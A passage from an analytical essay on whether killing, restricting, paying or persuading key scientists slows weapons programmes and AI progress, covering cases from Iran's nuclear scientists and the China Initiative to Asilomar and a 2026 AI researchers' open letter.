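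The gun was never finished. Bull conceived the project and ran it through his own company, so it may well have had a truck factor of one. But British customs officers seized parts for the gun about three weeks after his death, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, so the project would probably have failed even if he had lived. His death also did little to protect Israel from long-range attack, because Iraq had missiles that did not depend on him and fired about 40 of them at Israel in early 1991.

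### Iran from 2007 to 2020

Israel has long regarded an Iranian nuclear weapon as a threat to its existence. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

News media first linked a death to a campaign against Iran's nuclear programme when Ardeshir Hassanpour died in January 2007, though Tobey notes that it may have been an industrial accident. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who went on to head Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence agencies considered the founder of Iran's secret weapons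 programme. Iran blamed Israel for these attacks, and in several cases the United States too. Israel did not claim them, but a senior American official told CNN that Israel was behind the killing of Fakhrizadeh.

The total depends on which deaths a researcher accepts as killings and who counts as a nuclear scientist. The United States Institute of Peace's (USIP) *Timeline* says that Iran and others blamed Israel for killing five nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six before June 2025, and Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007. Including Hassanpour would raise USIP's count to six, and including two scientists who died suddenly within days of each other in 2022 would raise it to eight. Iranian officials reportedly blamed Israel for both of the 2022 deaths, but one of the scientists was a geologist and the other an aerospace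 engineer.

Iran's own statements have added to the confusion. After the attack on Rezaeinejad, state media first gave a physics professor's name for the victim, then said he was an electronics student. A deputy minister said Rezaeinejad had no connection to the nuclear programme, but Tobey notes that the programme's head later confirmed that he did.

Iran kept expanding the visible part of its nuclear programme despite these killings. USIP reports that Iran's main enrichment plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2010. By late 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 across all its plants. However, centrifuge counts are a poor measure of what the killings achieved, because several of the dead were suspected of secret weapons research, which could have stalled while the enrichment plants kept adding machines.

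The killing of Fakhrizadeh had clearer political effects. In *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, Perkovich (2020) argued that its main purpose was to stop Iran from negotiating with Joe Biden, who had just won the American presidential election. He doubted the two assumptions behind the view that it was mainly meant to prevent an Iranian bomb: that Iran had decided to build one, and that losing one senior official would slow the work or change the supreme leader's mind.

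Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that, as Agahi describes it, required the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, use more advanced centrifuges, and cut back some IAEA monitoring if other countries did not lift sanctions. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Iran reached 20 percent in January 2021. It began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion damaged its main enrichment plant.

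This expansion had other causes besides the killing. The United States had left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019. Members of parliament had introduced the bill before Fakhrizadeh died, but President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it. Anger over the killing made the bill much harder to resist. Iran may have lost expertise with Fakhrizadeh, but its stock of highly enriched uranium soon grew.

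### The June 2025 war

On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. Israeli leaders said that Iran could quickly assemble a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not actively trying to build one. Israelis still disagree about how close Iran was. At a conference that Ynetnews reported on in July 2026, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence said that anyone who thought Iran was about to fire a nuclear bomb at Tel Aviv had "no connection to reality". A former senior security official replied that Iran had come uncomfortably close.

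Israel killed nuclear scientists in the first hours and over the following days. Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attack, was among the dead. Jordan and Whitlark describe three differences from earlier attacks: Israel killed many scientists at once, did so while bombing nuclear facilities, and immediately took responsibility.

Estimates of the number of Iranian scientists killed by Israel range from six to 20. AFP's *Six nuclear scientists killed in Israel attack on Iran* (2025) relayed Iranian media's first count of six. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) reported two Israeli figures later that month. A year later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, put the number at 20, according to Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026).

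| Number killed | Source of the count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 | Iranian media, via AFP | Deaths reported on 13 June 2025 |
| 9 | Israeli military, via Arab News | The opening wave of attacks |
| At least 14 | Israel's ambassador to France, via Arab News | Physicists and engineers killed by 23 June |
| 11 | Israeli military, via the Institute for Science and International Security | Senior scientists on a published list |
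| 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The Israeli list and eight others named in Iranian media |
| 20 | Netanyahu, via CCTV | The year or so up to July 2026 |

The early figures are low partly because the attacks were still going on. Iranian state television reported another scientist's death on 24 June, after an earlier strike had killed his 17-year-old son. The later figures differ mainly in whom they count. The Institute for Science and International Security identified nine of Israel's eleven as former members of the weapons programme that Iran closed in 2003 or 2004. It found no such link for the other eight people in its total, but little public information exists about them. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another may have died only because he was in the building next door. Netanyahu's figure appears to combine the 2025 and 2026 wars, so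 it doesn't show how many scientists died in each.

The ambassador, Joshua Zarka, said the deaths had set the programme back by "quite a number of years". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in nuclear proliferation, expected the next generation to rebuild it. He thought Iran's substitutes were less qualified but would "get the job done eventually".

The Institute for Science and International Security expects a slow recovery partly because Iran lost much of an experienced group at once in 2025, whereas the six earlier killings were relatively isolated. Israel also threatened other scientists over social media and offered rewards to informants. The institute thinks recruits will now have to consider the risk to themselves and perhaps their families, and the possibility that a colleague is an informer.

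The importance of the number killed depends on the size of the group they came from. Jordan and Whitlark point out that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran, and 14 deaths would be a tiny share of those, but few of them can have had weapons experience. Outsiders don't know how many experienced designers Iran had. If it had fifty to seventy, as the United States did in the late 1980s, the eleven on Israel's list would have been between 16 and 22 percent of them, which is close to the share that German mathematics lost in 1933 and 1934.

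### The 2026 war and what remained of the programme

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, in the first hour and much of the political and military leadership over the following weeks. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) noted that Iran quickly replaced the dead and continued fighting. According to a report carried by the American radio station WHMI, the dead included Hossein Jabal Amelian, who headed the military research organisation that Western governments link to nuclear weapons work. Experts cited in the report expected Iran to fill the vacant posts but to have more difficulty rebuilding the lost expertise. They also worried that scientists and uranium might end up in other hands if the state lost control, although one of them, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, thought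 that risk was still low.

A ceasefire began on 8 April. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June and gave themselves 60 days to settle the nuclear question. The deadline passed in August without a deal.

By then, inspectors had been unable to inspect most of the programme for over a year. The IAEA withdrew its staff after the 2025 attacks because the work had become unsafe. In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. Inspectors have not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they have inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, most recently in September. Iran told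 the agency in November that it could not discuss wider inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential.

Iran had stopped cooperating with inspectors in response to the whole attack, so the killings alone did not cause the loss of inspections. But they made Iran's demand for secrecy easier to defend, because inspectors normally learn the names and duties of important staff.

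In late 2026, Iran's nuclear programme was badly damaged but not eliminated. The strikes destroyed or severely damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not accounted for its most highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA puts at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but have been unable to verify it since the 2025 war.

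There may also be a fourth plant. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next morning, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Ephraim Asculai worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), he credits the strikes and earlier operations with a substantial delay, but thinks the military damage may add only "another two or three years". He believes Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs and most of the equipment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes a similar view from Ellie Geranmayeh of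 the European Council on Foreign Relations, who said the capability was "largely still there".

Asculai's view conflicts with the Institute for Science and International Security's claim that rare expertise was lost when the scientists were killed. He had no obvious reason to play down the attacks' success, since he was a former official of the country that carried them out. But he was speaking about the whole programme, including uranium enrichment, while the institute's claim concerns the much smaller group that knew how to build a weapon.

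Iran's intentions may have changed more than its abilities. Ali Khamenei had publicly said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, told the July conference that "the dominant voices in Iran today" considered such weapons necessary. She added that Iran might still decide against building one.

### Why the effect of the killings is hard to isolate

Weapons programmes have no matched controls like those in the studies of sudden deaths. Jordan and Whitlark's data cover only nine nuclear programmes, and states attacked the programmes they feared most. If those were also the most determined and best funded, they would tend to recover better than others, making attacks look less effective than they were.

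In Iran, the killings always coincided with other measures. While attackers were killing scientists between 2010 and 2012, a computer virus destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and foreign governments imposed much tougher sanctions. The 2015 agreement then restricted the programme for reasons largely unrelated to who was working on it. In July 2020, just before the killing of Fakhrizadeh, an explosion set the main enrichment site back by months. An attack on the same site in April 2021 caused damage that could take up to nine months to repair. In the 2025 war, Israel killed scientists, bombed their laboratories and destroyed their records.

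These delays can't simply be added up. A bomb needs both enriched uranium and a finished weapon design, and a country can work on the two at once. If the uranium takes *m* months and the design takes *w*, the bomb is ready after

max(*m*, *w*)

months. Suppose Iran needed 6 months for the uranium and 12 for the design, and the loss of its scientists added a year to the design work. By itself, that would move the date from 12 months to 24. Now suppose that bombing also pushed the uranium back to 30 months. Iran would then need 30 months whether or not anyone had killed the scientists, so the killings would have added nothing. If, however, Iran could still reach its old stock and enrich it quickly, the design would set the date and the whole year would count. The numbers are invented, but they show why the fate of the missing uranium matters even for judging what the killings achieved.

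Political decisions also make the effect of the killings harder to judge. Zarka said in 2025 that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without repeated setbacks. This may be true, but American intelligence agencies believed that Iran's leaders had never ordered a bomb, which would also explain why Iran had none. If the agencies were right, the killings at most lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb once its leaders ordered one.

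The attackers' assessments are not reliable enough to settle the question. The Allies overestimated the German bomb program, and Harel apparently overestimated the Egyptian rockets. After the bombing of Iraq's reactor, foreign intelligence agencies missed most of what Iraq built in secret. Outsiders learned the truth about Germany and Iraq only after defeating them in war, examining their sites and papers, and questioning their staff. The IAEA might have obtained some of the same kind of information about Iran without a war, but its inspectors can no longer visit the relevant sites.

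## Restricting, redirecting and persuading scientists

Governments have taken far more scientists off weapons work by restricting or paying them than by attacking them, and scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to hold back. These methods do much less harm than killing scientists, and economists have measured the effects of some of them.

### Two American security cases

Qian Xuesen left China for the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. According to the Linda Hall Library, he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 he went to Germany to interview rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. According to Macmillan's textbook feature *Qian Xuesen*, the US government revoked his security clearance a year later, after the Communists had taken power in China.

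Qian decided to return to China, but the US government would not let him leave, apparently because officials wanted his knowledge of secret work to go out of date first. Qi writes in *Qian Xuesen* that they detained him near Los Angeles for more than ten days, and that he then spent five years under both a deportation order and house arrest. In 1955 the United States released him in exchange for American pilots whom China had captured during the Korean War.

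Soon after the United States deported him, Qian Xuesen took charge of China's new missile research academy. Dan Kimball, a senior US navy official when the case began, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The South China Morning Post's *US outcast who founded missile programme* credits the system Qian helped to build with China's missiles and its later space flights.

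How much time China gained is less clear. The Soviet Union gave China missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built, tested in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. China would presumably have had that missile without Qian. He probably made more difference after the Soviet advisers left in 1960 and China had to rely on engineers he had helped to train.

Qian did more than carry American designs to China. Aftergood (2008) notes that he left the United States a month before the government awarded the first contract for the Titan missile, in October 1955. The US Defense Intelligence Agency was therefore wrong to claim, in a 1998 briefing, that he had worked on the Titan and taken its technology to China. His technical secrets may have become outdated during his five years of detention, but he could still teach and run a large project.

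Robert Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance had little effect on the pace of nuclear weapons work. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance in December 1953, partly for his past Communist associations and partly for his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing of nearly four weeks in the spring of 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract ran out.

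Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos in 1945, and the United States had tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, so no weapon depended on him by then. The board also concluded that opposition from him and other advisers had delayed the start of concerted work on the hydrogen bomb. If so, his opposition while he held a clearance slowed the programme more than the loss of his clearance did. The hearing divided American physicists, many of whom shunned Edward Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer.

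### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. It affected enough people for economists to study what restriction usually does to research, which two cases can't show. Many of its cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

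Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 90 percent of those charged were of Chinese heritage, and that the Biden administration closed the programme in February 2022, calling it "not the right approach". The NIH had been running its own investigations since 2018, which involved at least 214 scientists.

The effects spread well beyond the people under investigation. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the first group's biomedical publications fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to them by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, scientists said they had lost funding, had fewer students and collaborators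 from China, and had become reluctant to start new projects there.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across science and engineering in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the matched controls and were more likely to change topic. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the controls. Among scientists who changed topic, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues lost no more federal funding than the controls, except in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology, where switching did not help.

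For someone who wants to slow a particular field, a scientist leaving it for another topic counts as a success. Because these scientists keep doing research, total research output falls by less than output in the field under pressure. But the China Initiative was a crude way to redirect scientists, because it affected them based on whom they had worked with, largely regardless of how dangerous their research was.

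The China Initiative also encouraged scientists to leave the country. According to research reported in Chemistry World, 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2021, up from 900 in 2010, and the departure rate was 75 percent higher in the last three years of the period. Departures had been rising steadily before 2018, so the initiative can explain only part of the increase. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. They warn that their sample was not random and probably exaggerates the harm.

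Departures have continued since the programme ended. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen prominent scientists who left American posts for China in 2026. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that such returns may hurt the United States less than many people think.

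The restrictions hurt Chinese science as well. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans to those who had often worked with Europeans. The first group's citations fell by 6 percent and their papers in top journals by about 9 percent. These researchers did not find equally good collaborators elsewhere. By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000.

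Aghion and colleagues still call the overall effect on China modest, because the lost collaborations reduced its total number of papers by only 4 percent and its output in top journals kept growing. The shortfall of 12,000 top papers, which may seem more than modest, comes from extending the results for one group to the whole country. Aghion and colleagues also mention a similar study that found a considerably smaller effect on the researchers involved. The safest conclusion is that the restrictions slowed thousands of scientists in both countries without stopping any field.

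### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was requiring people doing strategically important AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that DeepSeek staff had begun handing in their passports soon after the company released its R1 model in 2025. It also reports that, around the same time, officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, because they might leak technical information or the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* adds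 that investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad. The article advises other countries not to copy such controls.

These limits are meant to protect China's AI work, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's travel reviews in the 1950s were meant to protect American weapons work. They could still slow China's AI work a little. Collins found that scientists learned to build lasers through visits, and people who can't travel can't pass on tacit knowledge in person or acquire it abroad. The limits may also deter Chinese researchers overseas from going home. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

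### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. In 1992 they agreed with Japan and Russia to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began operating in March 1994. Institutes sent it proposals for civilian projects, and the member governments chose which to fund. Agahi presents this approach as an alternative to killing experts, one that left scientists' knowledge intact but gave them less reason to sell it.

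Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first executive director, says in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (2012) that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part. International contributions exceeded $1 billion, or roughly $33,000 per scientist over 18 years. The projects included oral measles vaccines and airborne lasers that detect leaks in pipelines. Schweitzer had expected the centre to last ten years. Russia gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw, saying the work was complete, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

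The number of participants does not show that the money prevented anyone from building weapons. The National Academies noted in a 1996 review that the centre often paid for only part of a scientist's time, so recipients could still do weapons research the rest of the time. The funding also could not stop a determined spy, and the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage.

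A similar programme run by the US Department of Energy had trouble reaching weapons scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 97 of the programme's projects, which involved about 6,450 scientists. More than half of these scientists did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the programme may have kept some weapons institutes running.

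Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, studied whether Western grants changed what scientists were willing to do. In 2002 and 2003, they surveyed just over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. About a fifth of all respondents said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, the figure was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. Grants from Russian sources made no difference.

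Ball took this as proof that "the programs work", but the evidence is weaker than that because the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who preferred the West may have been more likely to apply for its money, and Western funders may have chosen people with better prospects at home. The survey also left out the institutes of Russia's atomic energy ministry, which refused access, and its questions were about what people would consider doing, which is often different from what they do. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate the programme's own work.

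Another grant programme allowed a fairer comparison. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who had only just qualified with otherwise similar scientists who had only just missed. For example, a physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 qualified, but would have missed out if the oldest paper had been published in 1987.

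At this margin, Ganguli estimates that a grant added 4.8 papers between 1994 and 2002, compared with a baseline of 3.5, and raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 from about 50 to 90 percent. The exact sizes are uncertain because not everyone who qualified took the money, so Ganguli scaled up the difference between the two groups more than sixfold. The effect was larger outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other sources of income.

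The grants had mixed effects on emigration. Among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, the individual grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points. A further $1,000 for the teams of the most cited scientists raised the team leaders' emigration by 5.7 points, perhaps because the leaders kept publishing and so remained attractive to foreign employers.

Ganguli studied basic researchers, few of whom were probably designing weapons. The results do show that a small sum can keep scientists in their jobs when the alternative is poverty. But the Soros grants increased research, and someone who wants to slow a field needs scientists to leave it. Getting them to leave would cost far more where their employers already pay them well.

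### Scientists who held back

Leo Szilard's 1939 appeal shows how easily a voluntary agreement can break down. He persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in New York to delay their papers on whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which was doing the same experiments, refused to join and published in March and April. The New York group then published too. In April, German physicists wrote to their government about possible uses of nuclear energy.

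Szilard had more success after war began in Europe. In 1940, American physicists agreed to submit sensitive papers to a committee that could hold them back. Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German measurement in 1941 wrongly suggested that graphite would not work, and the German programme came to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, since some German scientists suspected impurities and purer graphite would have been expensive. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

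Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of the year, after learning that Germany had given up on building one. His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested its first bomb seven months later. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade anyone to follow. Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

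Biologists paused some of their own genetic research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

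The pause lasted about seven months, though strict rules slowed some work for several more years. It hardly delayed the technology. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, when the NIH was already relaxing its rules. Berg and his colleagues had wanted time to make the work safer, so the short delay did not mean the pause had failed.

In the most recent case, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

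The letter therefore called for the ability to slow down but did not commit anyone to doing so. At least one company publicly supported it. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on ways of doing so.

### How the three routes compare

| | Restriction | Paid redirection | Voluntary restraint |
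|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on pace | Citations to affected researchers fell by about 6 to 10 percent, but expelling someone can help a rival | May stop skills from spreading; little evidence that it slows a working programme | None from Rotblat's departure; some months for certain experiments after Berg's letter |
| Reversibility | Orders are easy to lift, but people who leave may not return | High, since funders can stop paying | High, since anyone can resume work |
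| Consent | None | Yes, though poverty narrows the choice | Yes, from those who take part |
| Risk of driving work elsewhere | High if scientists leave, lower if the state keeps them in | Low while the money lasts | High if capable rivals carry on |

Restrictions on scientists are easier to reverse formally than to undo for the people involved. The US energy secretary annulled the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, 55 years after his death. A state can stop scientists from taking their work elsewhere by refusing to let them travel, but this overrides their wishes and perhaps their rights. If it leaves them in their jobs, as China has reportedly done, it has no reason to expect slower progress.

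Consent also makes a halt easier to verify, because scientists who agree to stop can tell others what they have stopped doing and help check that it has not resumed. Scientists who fear prosecution have good reason to say as little as possible, and the survey answers about avoiding federal grants suggest that many would rather keep away from the government altogether.

### When rivals do not join

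The main objection to voluntary restraint is that it fails when rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Even a company that wants a slowdown may therefore keep going.

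If its rivals continue at the same speed, a group that stops alone can delay a technology by no more than its lead. Losing the Irvine team, for example, would have delayed its protein structure by only about two months. The New York and Paris physicists were only days or weeks apart, so Szilard could have gained very little time without Joliot-Curie's cooperation. Secrecy is even more fragile, because a single publication ends it. If ten groups each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a result secret, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰).

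Supporters reply that voluntary restraint can prepare binding rules. The Asilomar agreement became the basis of the NIH's June 1976 guidelines, which were compulsory for anyone it funded. The wartime government likewise replaced the physicists' voluntary censorship with official secrecy. thezvi makes a similar case for the 2026 letter, arguing that unless someone lays the groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means.

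This reply is convincing where a single authority can bind nearly everyone who matters. The NIH funded much of the relevant American research, and most companies followed its guidelines voluntarily. But the NIH had no power over secret programmes abroad. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods.

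AI companies in several countries would need rules that each could see the others obeying. If they had a reliable way to check, a company could promise to slow down provided its rivals did the same, and it would lose little if they refused. Without one, it would have to trust its rivals to keep their promises.

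## How far AI progress depends on particular people

A strategy to slow AI through individuals can work only if the whole field depends on a few of them. Economists have studied sudden deaths among biomedical researchers, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI researchers, so the evidence is less direct. Most of it concerns what companies pay, how closely they follow one another, and where the improvements in their models come from.

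### Signs of dependence

In the summer of 2025, news media reported that Meta was offering some AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more, which suggests that the company thought they would be hard to replace.

The offers are weaker evidence of how much the field as a whole depends on particular researchers. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes it 1 percent more efficient saves $500 million a year, but the field hardly moves faster. Companies may also be paying partly to take a researcher from a competitor, and the researcher stays in the field either way.

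Small teams have made some very large advances. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much computing power this and other inventions saved. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computing power they needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the amount of computing power used. They extrapolated that this advantage was 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

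In 2022, a DeepMind team found a better way to divide computing power between model size and training data, which made training another 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88 percent of the gains up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The two papers have 30 authors in total.

The estimate relies on models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The reconstructed gains total about 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier study, so other inventions may have mattered more than the experiments suggest.

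Even if the shares are right, progress without the 30 authors would probably have been slower by much less than their shares suggest. Researchers in Montreal had introduced attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, in 2014. A team at Facebook published another alternative to networks like the LSTM a month before the Transformer paper. The DeepMind paper corrected advice that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier, and the mistake became more expensive as models grew, so others had a strong reason to look for it.

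Some people in the field also argue that research judgement is scarce, meaning that few of the many people who can run an experiment can tell which ones are worth running. Gundlach and colleagues give one reason this might matter. An invention whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so somebody has to decide whether to risk a large one. But nobody seems to have measured how many people have this judgement, or how much worse the next-best person's choices would be.

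### How closely laboratories follow one another

Several companies are very close in AI progress. If that progress depended on a handful of people, the companies that employed them should be far ahead of the rest. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and Google's best model was just behind, level with another of Anthropic's (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

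Companies with fewer resources are not far behind either. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days at its release in November. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

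Other measures mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

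None of these figures measures how long progress would stall if the leading company lost its best people. Developers of open-weight models can see from the leaders' products what is possible, and can train their own models on those products' outputs. Without a leader to follow, they would probably take longer than three months to make the same advances. But the other leading companies would remain, and some of them are less than three months behind.

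Methods spread through papers, and rivals used both the Transformer and DeepMind's findings soon after publication. The leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models, so staff moves matter more for spreading methods. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that have it. People also carry tacit knowledge, as they did between the laser laboratories Collins studied.

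Companies have also kept improving their models after losing senior staff. A group of OpenAI employees left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Most of OpenAI's eleven founders had left by the end of 2024, and the company has released several stronger models since.

This record is only suggestive. We don't know how fast OpenAI would have moved if everyone had stayed, and staff who resign can hand over their work first. Most importantly, people who leave an AI company usually keep working on AI. The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic stayed in the field, and their models now compete with OpenAI's for first place.

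### Computing power, data and ideas

AI models improve through more computing power, better data and better methods. The more of that improvement comes from computing power, the less the pace of progress should depend on who has the ideas.

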